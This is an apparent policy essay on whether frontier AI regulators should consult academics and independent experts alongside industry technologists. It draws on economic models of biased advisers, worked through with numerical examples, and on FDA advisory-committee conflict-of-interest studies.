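# Academics, Industry Technologists and Independent Experts as Advisers to Frontier AI Regulators

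## The question, the regulators and the ways experts reach them

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the United States, the AI Security Institute in Britain and the European AI Office now test these models or oversee their developers. Only the European office has a law to enforce. The United Nations also has a scientific panel on AI. All of these bodies need technical advice, and most people who have recently helped build a frontier model work, or have worked, for one of the companies.

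Should a regulator that takes advice from industry technologists also consult academics and independent experts? Industry technologists are engineers, researchers and managers with a current or recent job at a frontier company. Academics work mainly for a university or public research institute, and independent experts have no current job or contract with a company under supervision. The answer depends on whether a different kind of adviser improves decisions enough to justify the extra seat, the extra time and another reader of confidential documents. Academics may therefore be worth adding even if engineers are indispensable and know more about training a model. Proof that engineers have a stake in the outcome is not by itself a reason to exclude them.

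### Supervision and its decisions

The proposal that governments should supervise AI developers much as they supervise banks owes a good deal to Peter Wills, who wrote on it for the research organisation GovAI. *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers* defines supervision as the power to gather non-public information outside any formal investigation, combined with discretion over what to do with it. Bank supervisors read internal documents, interview staff at every level and look at new products before they reach the market. For AI, Wills proposes that legislators forbid certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless the developer submits to supervision. The developer would then report regularly on its work, safety measures and test results. Officials would begin by spreading good practice from one company to another. If they found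 a serious risk, they could delay a release, require changes or, in an extreme case, revoke a licence.

Wills concedes that discretion is also a weakness, because supervisors may act arbitrarily or become deferential towards companies that pay far better than the state does. His longer article, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, therefore reserves supervision for cases where no other form of regulation can achieve the goal, the goal outweighs the risk of trusting officials with discretion, and supervision could work. He thinks frontier AI meets these conditions. Discretion also makes the choice of advisers more important, because a supervisor keeps making judgements that advice can change, while advisers have little left to influence once a statute has fixed a threshold and a penalty.

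In *Radical Optionality* (2026), Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI do not go this far. They want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now and to spend almost without limit on the ability to regulate later, through reporting duties, audits, testing and, above all, staff. Both plans involve much the same technical decisions.

One question for regulators is which models or companies to cover. California's bill SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024 and the governor vetoed, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model built on a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million, excluding earlier experiments. Winter and Bullock conclude that an agency should define what is covered, because it can revise the definition faster than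 a legislature can. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, would cover large developers rather than particular models or uses. To choose between these approaches, officials need someone who knows what a cost or computing threshold tracks and how a company might evade it.

Testing before release requires decisions about which dangerous abilities to look for, which version of the model to test, whether to leave safeguards on, and how hard to try to elicit the abilities. The supervisor must also judge the developer's safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Much of that work is noticing what evidence is missing. After an incident, somebody has to determine whether the cause was a local fault or a weakness that other models share. Officials also have to choose conditions for a release, such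 as limiting it to a few customers at first, requiring a repair before wider sale, or monitoring the system afterwards. *Position: Technical Research and Talent is Needed for Effective AI Governance* (2024) gives an overlapping list of tasks that require technical staff: deciding which systems count as high-risk, what developers should disclose, and whether they comply.

### Who knows what

People who work at frontier companies, or recently left them, tend to know how those companies build and deploy models, including where practice differs from written policy. Knowledge of how to measure and test models is spread more widely, across company teams, government institutes, university researchers and third-party evaluators (private organisations outside both the developers and government, such as METR and Apollo Research). Economists, lawyers, doctors, security specialists, sector regulators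 and the people affected have most of the knowledge about how harm arises in society.

Job titles match this division poorly. Kolt and colleagues, in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, want developers to report information about their own systems because they have privileged access to it. Yet Howell (2024), in *Who Will Monitor the AI Monitors?*, points out that even insiders are still learning what their technologies can do. A professor of computer science may know no more about labour markets than an engineer does. Mittelsteadt (2023), in *The Crisis of Technical Deference in AI Policy*, describes a federal task force on a shared computing resource for researchers, to which Congress required that twelve technical experts be appointed. The underlying problem was economic, namely whether the cost of computing keeps newcomers out of AI, but the task force gave it two paragraphs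 in a 104-page report. Mittelsteadt believes that computing costs are mostly no barrier, which looks doubtful for frontier models, but even if he is wrong, the experts' skills did not match the problem. Similarly, a regulator that adds a machine-learning professor to a panel of engineers gains a second opinion on testing but still has nobody who studies harm.

### Routes into the regulator

An adviser's influence also depends on how they reach the regulator. The five routes below are common, though details vary between bodies.

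| Route | Power over the decision | Access to company information |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent post | Drafts or takes decisions and can use the regulator's legal powers | Broad and lasting |
| Secondment (a temporary posting from another employer) | Much like a permanent official's, until the term ends | Broad, though good rules shut off files on the home employer |
| Advisory panel | Recommends; officials may decline | Whatever officials choose to show |
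| Paid contract | No formal say, but may write the test or report on which the decision rests | Whatever the contract specifies |
| Board seat | A vote | Board papers, which staff usually prepare |

Panels are quick and cheap to set up, as von Knebel notes in *Bridging the Expertise Gap*, a policy brief for the Canadian AI institute Mila, but their membership can decide their conclusions. He cites the European Union's High-Level Expert Group on AI, which had four ethicists among its 52 members and dropped proposed red lines on autonomous weapons and surveillance of citizens. Secondments give regulators people who know current practice, but they also raise the suspicion that these advisers are thinking about the jobs they will return to. A ban on later industry employment eases that suspicion but may deter good candidates. Winter and Bullock suggest something between a contract and a secondment,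 a "reserve corps" of private-sector experts whom the American government could call in during an emergency.

Board seats give outsiders the most formal power. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) proposes a board for a single state-run project to build very advanced AI. Technical experts would be full members, and the board's recommendations would be binding. The model for this board is the US Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, whose members must by law have demonstrated competence in nuclear safety. That requirement is hard to copy because nobody has settled what counts as expertise in large-scale AI risks.

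### Conflict of interest, bias and capture

A conflict of interest is a secondary interest, such as pay, shares, funding or a hoped-for job, that could sway a person's judgement, whether or not it does. Bias is a systematic lean in the advice a person gives, whatever its cause. Regulatory capture is an outcome against the public interest caused by the regulated industry's influence on its regulator.

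Conflicts of interest, bias and capture can each occur without the others. Suppose a supervisor has to decide whether a company must repeat a flawed safety test before releasing a model. One adviser is an engineer on leave from the company who owns shares in it. Despite this conflict of interest, she spots the flaw and recommends a repeat, which will cost her money. The other adviser is a professor who takes no money from any company but is biased. He recommends a long delay, as he has for every model for years, regardless of the evidence. The supervisor follows the engineer's advice, so there is no capture. Now suppose that both advisers are unbiased, have no financial stake and recommend a repeat. The company persuades a minister that delay will lead to job losses, the minister presses the supervisor, and the model is released without a repeat test. The regulator has been captured even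 though its advisers were sound. A ban on advisers who own shares would have excluded the engineer but not the professor, and it would not have prevented the minister's intervention. How often advisers with conflicts of interest are also biased is an empirical question.

Some writers use "capture" more broadly. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) adopts the economist Ernesto Dal Bó's definition, which includes any process by which special interests affect state intervention. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, searched news articles and identified 27 patterns of "corporate capture", which are methods of influence that may fail. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, reserve the word for cases where industry bends regulation to put private welfare above public welfare, a narrower sense that requires more proof. Tran,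 Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, cite the scholar Daniel Carpenter's caution that a rule matching one group's wishes does not by itself establish capture. Ball observes in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that capture does not require corruption.

Von Knebel distinguishes three ways that companies can capture regulators. Material capture works through money and jobs, cultural capture through officials coming to identify with company staff, and information capture through dependence on facts that the company selects. Information capture is the most relevant to choosing advisers, because an outside expert might give the regulator a second source of facts.

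### Independent of whom

The strictest standard of independence bars experts from working for, contracting with or owning shares in the supervised companies. There may be few people in AI who meet it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) warns that many frontier experts hold equity in the companies and that excluding them all could leave too few qualified auditors. It recommends that lead auditors hold no direct equity in the company they audit and that everyone else involved disclose their holdings.

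Independence from funders is a separate matter, since a professor may have no company contract and still run a laboratory on company grants. A civil servant with neither shares nor grants still lacks independence from government, because he or she answers to a minister who may want investment. Experts may also lack independence from their own school of thought. A tenured researcher with no outside ties may have built her reputation on the view that catastrophe is near, or that such talk is marketing, and changing her mind would damage that reputation.

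According to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), disclosure and recusal can manage financial conflicts, while political and ideological conflicts are harder to identify and contain. A regulator may therefore police shareholdings, which it can count, and overlook intellectual commitments. Affiliation is also a poor guide to an expert's conflicts. In a list of witnesses at US Senate hearings on AI, *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) places Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal under both academia and the technology industry.

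### The competing claims

Supporters of industry technologists can argue that these advisers have recent, detailed knowledge. Von Knebel worries a great deal about capture but still thinks almost all the expertise needed to govern frontier AI is inside the companies. An engineer who ran safety tests last year can tell which experiment is missing from a document that an outsider would think complete, and she knows roughly what a condition on release would cost to meet. Winter and Bullock report that two successive British governments made hiring researchers from frontier companies a performance measure for the AI Security Institute. The argument holds only if insiders' advice is just slightly biased, or if disclosure and recusal keep the bias in check. To argue against adding academics, supporters would also have to show that academics bring nothing the insiders lack.

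The case for academic advisers is that their interests differ from a company's, so their mistakes do not all run the same way, even if academics are no purer than engineers. Their freedom to publish judgements that others can check strengthens the case. Some evidence about what they contribute comes from Tran and colleagues, who extracted the sources cited in 2,664 substantive public comments on 40 American federal consultations. At equal length, comments from businesses contained less evidence overall, and comments from universities, government bodies and civil society contained significantly more research and legal sources. The study contrasts the "issue advocate", who brings evidence that narrows the options towards one policy, with the "honest broker", who brings evidence that widens them.

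A count of citations measures what reached the agencies, though, and is little guide to its quality or use. Tran and colleagues themselves cite an analysis of 854 federal rules in which roughly two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. The case for academics also depends on whether they keep up with frontier systems and are reasonably free of industry money. "Academic capture" came up as a channel of industry influence in 10 of Wei and colleagues' 17 expert interviews.

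Another view is that the mix of outside advisers matters less than in-house capacity, meaning the technical staff, computing power and access to models that a public body controls itself. Officials who cannot read a safety case have no good way to choose between an engineer and a professor who disagree about it. Winter and Bullock call recruiting and keeping top talent the most important factor in building government capacity for AI. Von Knebel warns that borrowed expertise can deepen a regulator's dependence over time if the regulator learns nothing from it.

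Regulators have difficulty building their own expertise. Winter and Bullock write that private pay can exceed government salaries by orders of magnitude, and that even Britain, which gives its institute about ten times the funding of the American centre, spends far less than they think rational. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) reports that the independent experts who led the drafting of the EU's code of practice for AI models doubted whether the EU had the resources to enforce its rules. Hiring experts also doesn't remove conflicts of interest, because a regulator recruits largely from the same industry technologists and academics who would otherwise advise it, and they bring the same shareholdings, loyalties and prospects of a later job in industry.

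## What models of biased advisers predict

Officials have to decide how far to believe any adviser who may want a particular outcome. Economists have modelled this problem since the early 1980s, usually with company bosses, legislatures or stockbrokers in mind. Their models show when a second adviser helps, even if she is no more trustworthy than the first, and when she adds nothing. Much of what the models imply for AI regulators depends on whether academics lean differently from industry technologists, which has to be judged from data on careers, funding and opinions.

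### One adviser who wants a little more

Most models of biased advisers go back to *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982). In its model, an informed sender gives a message to a receiver, who then makes a decision that affects both. Economists call the message "cheap talk" because it affects them only through that decision and commits neither of them to anything.

Suppose officials must decide how widely a company may release a new model, on a scale from 0 (to nobody) to 1 (to everybody at once). The right answer depends on how well the safeguards work. The engineer advising the officials knows the right answer exactly, but they know only that every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. Their loss is the square of the gap between their decision and the right answer. The engineer prefers a decision that is higher than the right answer by a bias, b, and her loss is the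 square of the gap between the officials' decision and the one she prefers. Suppose b is 0.1 and everyone knows this. If the right answer is 0.5, she prefers 0.6.

Precise advice now fails because no exact figure has a stable meaning. If the officials believed her figures, she would report 0.6 when the truth was 0.5. They expect this and subtract 0.1. She expects the subtraction and reports 0.7, so they subtract 0.2, and so on.

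Officials can still trust vague advice. Suppose the engineer says only "narrow" or "wide", and the officials take "narrow" to mean a right answer below 0.3 and "wide" to mean one above it. Their best decision is then the middle of the category, 0.15 or 0.65. When the right answer is exactly 0.3, the engineer would like 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both decisions, so she doesn't mind which they take. Below 0.3 she prefers 0.15 and above it she prefers 0.65, so she has no reason to lie. An even split at 0.5 would fail, because the decisions would be 0.25 and 0.75, and an engineer who saw 0.45 would want 0.55 and call it "wide". The split has to move down to 0.3 to remove that incentive. This makes the upper category more than twice as broad as the lower one, so the officials learn least about the cases where a wide release might be justified.

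Crawford and Sobel proved that in equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing only its own behaviour, advice always takes this form of coarse categories. *A Model of Expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 1999) restates Crawford and Sobel's formula for the case above. With N categories, the nth dividing line falls at n/N − 2n(N − n)b. If the bias b is 0.1, the line between two categories falls at 0.3. With three categories, the first line would fall below zero, so the engineer can credibly use at most two.

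With no advice, the officials would choose 0.5 and have an expected squared error of 1/12, or about 0.083. The engineer's two categories cut this to about 0.031. A smaller bias allows finer advice. Krishna and Morgan show that an adviser with a bias of 1/40 can use four categories, divided at 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, which leaves an error of 0.0083. Once the bias reaches 0.25, even two categories are impossible and the adviser conveys no information. These are best cases, because there is always another equilibrium in which the officials ignore the adviser and she, knowing this, gives uninformative advice.

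The vagueness also hurts the engineer, whose expected loss is about 0.041 but would be only 0.01 if she could commit to telling the truth. Both sides would therefore gain from evidence that officials can check. More surprisingly, the model implies that the officials would do better to let her decide. She would overshoot by 0.1 every time, for a squared error of 0.01, which is about a third of their expected loss when they hear her advice and decide themselves.

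That comparison assumes the expert's knowledge is fixed, but Deimen and Szalay (2017) let the expert choose what to learn. An expert who makes the decision learns only what is best for himself, while one who has to persuade somebody else may find that the listener discounts self-serving information. Deimen and Szalay identify conditions in which the second expert therefore gathers information that is equally useful to both sides, which makes taking his advice better than letting him decide.

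### A second adviser with the same facts

Krishna and Morgan add another adviser. Both advisers know the right answer exactly, everyone knows both advisers' biases, and each adviser speaks once, in turn and in public. Since both know the answer, the second to speak has no new facts to add and can help only by changing what the first is willing to say.

If both lean the same way, she doesn't help. Suppose that two possible decisions lie close together. In some cases both advisers will prefer the higher one, so whoever speaks first can push the figure up, confident that the other will go along. Krishna and Morgan work through a pair with biases of 1/40 and 1/9. Alone, the milder adviser leaves an error of 0.0083 and the stronger one 0.0332. If neither knew about the other, officials could combine their reports and get 0.0081, a trivial gain. When each does know, the best result in which both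 of them influence the decision has an error of 0.0247, about three times what the milder adviser would have given alone, because her advice becomes vaguer too. Officials should consult her and leave the other out. (The result assumes that a higher right answer never leads to a lower decision.)

The outcome is very different when the advisers have opposite biases. Suppose an academic who wants a narrower release than the officials do advises alongside the engineer with her bias of 0.1. He names a figure first. The officials adopt it unless the engineer objects and names a figure at least 0.2 higher, in which case they adopt hers. If the right answer is 0.5, the engineer wants 0.6. When the academic says 0.5, she can accept it or object and get 0.7. Both are 0.1 from what she wants, so she accepts. If he says 0.45, she can object and get 0.65, which is much closer to what she wants. He would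 then end up with a wider release than if he had been honest, so he tells the truth.

Under this arrangement, the officials learn the exact answer whenever it is below 0.8. Above that, the threat fails because an objection would have to name a figure higher than 1, so the officials learn only that the answer is between 0.8 and 1. The expected squared error is about 0.0007, compared with 0.031 from the engineer alone. The construction works regardless of the size of the academic's bias, so he could be far more biased than the engineer and still be useful.

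The abstract of the published version, *A model of expertise* (2001), states that consulting two oppositely biased experts is always beneficial and that a debate with a chance of rebuttal may bring out the whole truth. The first claim needs a qualification from the 1999 text. An adviser whose bias is at least 0.5 in either direction on this scale is an "extremist", who would prefer the top (or bottom) of the scale whatever the facts. Two opposed extremists reveal nothing. One extremist can still be useful, but this may depend on who speaks first. With biases of −1/2 and +1/3, officials gain if the extremist speaks first and learn nothing if he speaks second. A regulator may therefore learn less than it hopes from pairing a company's most committed advocate with its most committed critic.

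Krishna and Morgan acknowledge that their assumptions are special. If the two advisers in their model spoke at the same time, officials could learn the whole truth, but that result fails if the advisers' knowledge contains even the slightest error. *A Delegation-Based Theory of Expertise* reaches the reverse conclusion in a different setting, where a second expert can help when equally or more biased than the first, and the decision maker prefers experts with equal biases to experts with opposite ones. So there is no general theorem that opposed advisers are best. Their advantage depends on what officials can do with the advice and how much the advisers know.

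### Advisers who make mistakes

Nobody who advises on frontier AI knows the right answer exactly. A second adviser can therefore also help by cancelling out some of the first one's mistakes.

Suppose officials need to know how many months a company should spend on repairs before a release. An adviser's estimate can be wrong because of bias, which is the same every time, and random error, which is measured by its variance. The expected squared error is the variance plus the square of the bias. An insider knows the system well, so her estimates have a variance of only 0.2, but they are half a month too short on average. Her expected squared error is 0.2 + 0.5² = 0.45. An academic knows the system less well, so his estimates have a variance of 0.6, but they are only 0.1 months too short on average. His expected squared error is 0.6 + 0.1² = 0.61, so if officials could pick only one adviser,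 they should pick the insider.

They do even better by averaging the two, if the random errors are independent. These numbers are invented to illustrate how the result changes with the academic's bias and errors.

| Estimate that officials use | Variance | Bias | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insider alone | 0.20 | 0.5 short | 0.45 |
| Academic alone | 0.60 | 0.1 short | 0.61 |
| Average of the two, independent errors | 0.20 | 0.3 short | 0.29 |
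| Average, but the academic is also 0.5 short | 0.20 | 0.5 short | 0.45 |
| The same, with errors correlated at 0.5 | 0.29 | 0.5 short | 0.54 |
| Average, but the academic is 0.5 too long | 0.20 | none | 0.20 |

With the academic's original bias, the average beats the better adviser by a wide margin, even though the academic is the worse judge. To reach 0.29 without him, officials would need five insiders with independent errors. No number of insiders could bring the figure below 0.25, because averaging does not reduce a bias that they all share. Adding an academic who shares the insider's bias brings no gain, and it does harm if he also tends to make the same mistakes. The last row shows the same effect of opposite biases that Krishna and Morgan found, though here it occurs because the biases simply cancel out.

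The unweighted average of two advisers' estimates has an expected squared error of (b₁ + b₂)²/4 + (v₁ + v₂ + 2c)/4, where b₁ and b₂ are the advisers' biases, v₁ and v₂ are their variances, and c is the covariance, which rises with the correlation between their errors. Adding the second adviser helps if this is less than v₁ + b₁², the expected squared error of the first alone. The gain comes from differences in the advisers' biases, their errors or both, and choosing an academic as the second adviser doesn't guarantee either kind of difference.

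Officials could improve on a plain average if they knew how accurate each adviser was. They could give the insider three times the academic's weight, which would bring the figure to 0.40 even with a shared bias of 0.5, as long as the errors were independent. With errors correlated at 0.5, the best possible weights would lower the figure only from 0.45 to just under 0.45.

An engineer and a professor are likely to make correlated errors when both base their views on a test report that the developer wrote. A regulator who consults both is largely hearing the same evidence twice. *Tell Me Why* (2025) offers a partial remedy in a model where experts report in turn. An opinion given without reasons combines all the information behind it, so later experts can't tell which parts they already have. If earlier experts also give their reasons, later ones can set aside what they already know, and the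 group learns faster and ends up better informed. Writing out reasons takes effort, so the paper proposes a payment scheme to encourage it. A regulator could at least require each adviser to say which evidence the advice depends on and where it came from.

If officials knew that the insider was always exactly 0.5 short, they could add half a month to each of her estimates, get an error of 0.2, and do without the academic. To learn that figure, though, they would need a long record of her estimates alongside the true values. Regulators will make few decisions of this kind, and after a delayed release nobody finds out what would have happened without the delay. Comparing her estimates with the academic's over many cases would show that the two advisers differ by 0.4 on average, but not which of them is nearer the truth.

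Biases also vary from person to person. If half of all engineers had no bias and the other half gave estimates a month too short, the average bias would be half a month, and correcting by that amount would be wrong for every engineer. An adviser who knows about the correction can allow for it in her next estimate. The same cycle of adjustments makes precise advice impossible in Crawford and Sobel's model. A second adviser with a different bias gives officials some protection even when they cannot measure either bias.

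### Advisers with opposed causes

The models so far assume that advisers already have their information. In practice, somebody has to find it by running an extra test, reading the logs or looking for a way around the safeguards. Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, ask how a decision maker can get people to do that work, and they defend the seemingly wasteful practice of hiring one person to argue each side. Beniers, Dur and Swank (2003), in *Sequential Advocacy*, set out this model and extend it.

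Suppose the default is a limited release. Evidence that the safeguards are strong would justify widening it, and evidence of a flaw would justify stopping it. If both kinds turn up, or neither does, the default stands. Searching for either kind takes effort that the officials cannot observe. They also cannot write a contract that pays for good evidence, because no court could verify it. Any reward therefore has to depend on the decision.

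A single investigator then has little reason to look at both sides, because two conflicting findings cancel out and leave the decision at the default, as if she had found nothing. Suppose each search takes 1 unit of effort and has a 40% chance of success. If she looks at one side only, she has a 40% chance of moving the decision away from the default. If she looks at both, her chance rises only to 48%, because she may find evidence on each side. Since the second search adds just 8 percentage points, she will do it only if she receives at least 12.5 units whenever the decision moves. Her expected reward is then 6 units for 2 units of effort. If each search had a 50% chance of success or better, no reward for moving the decision would be enough to make her search both sides.

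Two advocates solve the problem more cheaply. Each gets a reward only if the decision goes his or her way, which happens when that advocate finds evidence and the other does not. The chance of this is 24%, so a reward of about 4.2 units is enough. Each advocate's expected pay is then 1 unit, which equals the cost of the work. *Partisan Advocates* extends the argument, finding that partisan agents cost less to hire than impartial ones, especially under advocacy.

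Regulators have a reason to use industry technologists even if they are not impartial. A company engineer whose shares may rise on a wide release already has an incentive to find every argument for it, so the regulator gets those arguments without paying for them. The search for flaws is likely to be neglected. An academic may gain a reputation by finding a flaw, but may also have a teaching load, no access to the model, and nothing to show for a month's work if the safeguards turn out to be sound. Regulators who want an advocate for the opposing side will probably have to pay for one.

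Timing also affects the cost. Beniers and colleagues point out that when both advocates search at once over two periods, one may find something early. The other can then at most restore the default, so the decision maker must also pay rewards when the default is chosen, and some of that money goes to advocates who did no work. If one advocate searches first and the other responds, the decision maker can base the second reward on what the first advocate found. Their example is a government budget, in which spending ministries make their bids before the finance ministry looks for cuts. A safety case followed by a paid critic's reply would have the same structure. However, searching in turn makes the decision slower or the search less thorough, and a regulator working to a company's release date may have little time.

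All of this assumes that the advocates cannot forge or conceal evidence. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* divides most theories of communication into two groups, cheap talk and "verifiable disclosure", in which people can withhold information but cannot lie. Advice on frontier AI mixes the two. A log of test runs is close to verifiable if officials can be sure it is complete, but an engineer's opinion that a model would behave the same way in ordinary use is cheap talk. Advocacy works best with verifiable evidence, and company staff hold most of it.

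### Further limits of the models

Crawford and Sobel's adviser knows the truth from the start, and Dewatripont and Tirole's advocates search where the decision maker tells them to. Real advisers have more freedom to remain ignorant. Pei (2015), in *Communication with Endogenous Information Acquisition*, changes Crawford and Sobel's model so that the sender must first acquire her information, usually at a cost. In the release example, an engineer who will only say "narrow" or "wide" has little reason to pay for tests that would distinguish 0.7 from 0.9. Denisenko, Hafer and Landa (2024), in *Competence and Advice*, consider advisers who may prefer not to gather relevant information. If a company never runs a test, it has no result that it must disclose. A second adviser helps only if she can run the test herself or get the regulator to demand it.

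Advisers may also divide the subject between them. *A Demand-Side Driven Explanation of Niche Lobbying* (Lefebvre and Martimort, 2026) describes interest groups that come to specialise in distinct types of policy information, with no group having a reason to do otherwise. The paper applies this to climate and biodiversity policy, but engineers and academics could specialise in the same way, with engineers reporting on the AI model and academics on its effects in society. The regulator would then get information on more questions, which is valuable, but it would have only one source on each and so no second report to average with the first.

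Concern for reputation creates a different problem. The advisers in *Information Aggregation in Debate* have no stake in the decision and want only to look like good forecasters, because the labour market rewards that. When they speak in turn, later speakers learn from earlier ones and may repeat the prevailing view against their own evidence. A junior academic could easily do this on a panel with a famous engineer. In the averaging example, a correlation of 0.5 between the errors of the insider and the original, less biased academic would raise their joint error from 0.29 to about 0.38. Collecting written opinions before anyone speaks would limit the copying. But it would also remove the public exchange between advisers, which kept opposed advisers honest in Krishna and Morgan's model. Officials could take written estimates first and hold the debate afterwards, though none of these models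 includes that combination.

The most doubtful assumption for a young regulator is that it understands the advice it hears. Officials in Crawford and Sobel's model know the adviser's bias and draw exactly the right inference from each message. In the scheme that set an academic against an engineer, officials also had to know how large an objection to require before they switched sides. Beniers and colleagues describe an earlier model by the economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts in which a sophisticated decision maker treats missing evidence as a warning, while an unsophisticated one learns only what someone tells him. Advisers with conflicting interests help the unsophisticated decision maker because each has a reason to reveal what the other would hide.

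That help is limited if the regulator cannot judge the evidence itself. Officials can average two estimates given in months, but if one adviser says a safeguard works and the other says it fails, they have to back one of them. In the averaging example, picking one of the two advisers at random each time would give officials an expected squared error of 0.53, compared with 0.45 from listening only to the insider.

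## What statistics show about conflicted committees and officials with industry careers

Models of biased advisers assume a bias of known size. To measure actual bias, researchers need many decisions on which advisers with and without industry ties recorded an opinion, and AI regulators are too new to have made that many. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a long record of such decisions. Before it decides whether a company may sell a new drug, it often asks a committee of outside scientists to vote in public, after an official reads out the members' financial ties. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds American medical research, has files on tens of thousands of grant applications and the scientists who reviewed them. Economists have also followed securities lawyers, bank supervisors and patent examiners who left government for industry.

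### Votes on drug committees

Lurie and colleagues (2006), in *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure*, reviewed the transcripts of 221 meetings of FDA drug committees between 2001 and 2004. They worked for Public Citizen, a consumer group that had threatened to sue the FDA in 2001 to get fuller disclosure, so they already had a position on the subject. They sorted each declared tie by type, such as shares, consulting, research contracts or paid lectures, and by whether it was with the company whose drug was under review or a competitor. At least one adviser declared a tie at 73% of the meetings. Recusal, in which a member with a serious conflict stays away, was rare, with 22 cases in four years.

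Only 76 meetings held a usable yes-or-no vote on a particular drug, and 34 of those votes were unanimous, so they could not show differences between members. For the other meetings where some members had ties, Lurie and colleagues compared members with and without ties at the same meeting. Both groups were judging the same drug, so its quality could not distort the comparison.

| Member's tie | Meetings compared | Likelihood of voting for the drug, relative to members without that tie | 95% confidence interval |
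|---|---|---|---|
| With the drug's maker | 11 | 0.74 | 0.39 to 1.39 |
| With a competitor | 18 | 1.20 | 1.12 to 1.28 |
| With either | 23 | 1.10 | 1.03 to 1.17 |

A ratio of 1.10 means that if 60% of the members without ties voted for a drug, about 66% of those with ties did. Lurie and colleagues wrongly describe it as a 10% greater likelihood, for each person with a conflict, that the meeting would favour the drug, and RAPS, a professional society for people who work in regulation, repeated that description. The ratio compares individual voters, and one voter's effect on a meeting's verdict depends on how close the vote is.

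Lurie and colleagues also ran 100,000 simulations of how members with ties would have voted if the ties made no difference. The simulations predicted that members with a tie to a competitor would cast about 29.5 votes for the drugs under review. They actually cast 36, a difference of six or seven votes that chance would not easily explain. For members with any kind of tie, the simulations found no significant difference. Both methods found an effect only for ties to a competitor.

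Leaving out the members with conflicts would not have reversed the verdict at any meeting. The margin in the drug's favour would have been smaller at 31 meetings, larger at eight and unchanged at four. Part of the change is not evidence of bias, because removing members can shrink the margin even when everyone agrees. If a committee votes 12 to 0 for a drug and three of the 12 have conflicts, leaving them out makes the vote 9 to 0.

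Another reason the verdicts did not change is that members with ties were usually a minority. The median meeting had nine committee members and four temporary voting consultants, and about 28% of these people declared a tie, or three or four out of 13. On an AI panel with three company engineers and two professors, the engineers could decide every vote on which the two groups disagreed.

Advisers with conflicts of interest can decide the outcome of a single meeting even if their average effect is modest. In 2005, a committee considered the risks of three painkillers called COX-2 inhibitors. Advisers who had received consulting fees from the makers cast 93% of their votes in the drugs' favour, compared with 56% for advisers without conflicts. Without the conflicted members, the committee would have recommended taking two of the three drugs off the market. Lurie and colleagues report these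 figures but did not include the meeting in their sample, which ended in 2004. The meeting made the newspapers, so it is a poor guide to how often this happens.

### One company or several

Oddly, advisers with ties to a competitor were friendlier to the drug under review. Lurie and colleagues suggest that there were too few meetings to detect an effect of ties to the drug's own maker, or that the FDA had already screened out the worst of those conflicts. Alternatively, any industry tie may reflect a generally favourable attitude to industry. If so, a rule against owning shares in the company under review would exclude a few people, but others with the same attitude would remain.

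*Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) used a much larger sample than Lurie and colleagues, with 15,739 votes by 1,379 members at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011. Members with financial ties only to the drug's maker were more likely to vote in the drug's favour, while members with ties to both the maker and other companies showed no such bias. Lurie and colleagues had put both groups in one category, which could have hidden an effect confined to one of them.

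One explanation is that a member paid by several competitors has less to gain from the success of any one of them. Another is that companies compete for the best-known experts, who have reputations to protect and can afford to lose a client. If the first explanation is right, an adviser with equal stakes in two rival AI companies has interests that roughly cancel out when a supervisor asks whether one of them may release a model. But both stakes give him a reason to oppose making every developer pay for three more months of testing. Pham-Kanter's finding about multiple ties therefore gives some reassurance about decisions on a single company's model, but very little about rules for the whole industry.

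Other studies of the FDA have had mixed results. An unpublished report from 2009 found no significant link between ties to the sponsoring company and votes for approval of drugs or devices. *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts* found that members with conflicts were slightly but consistently more likely to vote for approval under the FDA's own narrow definition of a conflict, but significantly less likely under a broader one. It found stronger evidence that votes depended on the experts' own characteristics, such as their level of expertise. Because the direction of the effect can change with the definition, regulators should be wary of any single figure for the bias that money causes.

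All these estimates describe conflicts that remained after the FDA's screening. At the time of Lurie and colleagues' study, the agency's rules automatically excluded anyone with more than $100,000 invested in an affected company. Advisers with much larger stakes might behave worse, so a regulator that screens less strictly cannot assume the effects will be as small.

A vote for approval is not necessarily a mistake. Consultants to drug companies may know the drugs better and may vote for them because they work. To find out who judged better, a researcher would have to compare the votes with what later happened to patients. Companies also choose whom to pay, and they may well pay scientists who already liked their products. In that case, taking away the money would not change the votes.

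Advisers who represent the public can also have conflicts. Lurie and colleagues counted 44 testimonies to FDA committees from patient groups that declared an organisational tie. In 32 of them, the group acknowledged money from a company whose products were at stake. Committees also give seats to a patient representative and a consumer representative. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026) point out in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* that the FDA has paid less attention to these representatives' links with organisations that drug companies support than to the conflicts of its scientists. An AI regulator that gives a seat to a civil-society group should ask who funds the group.

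### Separating favouritism from knowledge

Studies of committee votes can detect bias but cannot easily show whether better judgement makes up for it. The economist Danielle Li was able to measure both at the NIH, where committees of scientists review other scientists' applications for large grants. Some reviewers work on the same problems as the applicant, so they understand the proposal well, but they may also want their own field to get the money.

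Li (2013), in *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation*, starts from a version of Crawford and Sobel's model. A reviewer who works in the applicant's area can judge the application's quality better, but also benefits privately from its success. As in the original model, the committee should ignore him once his bias is large enough, and it then loses his knowledge.

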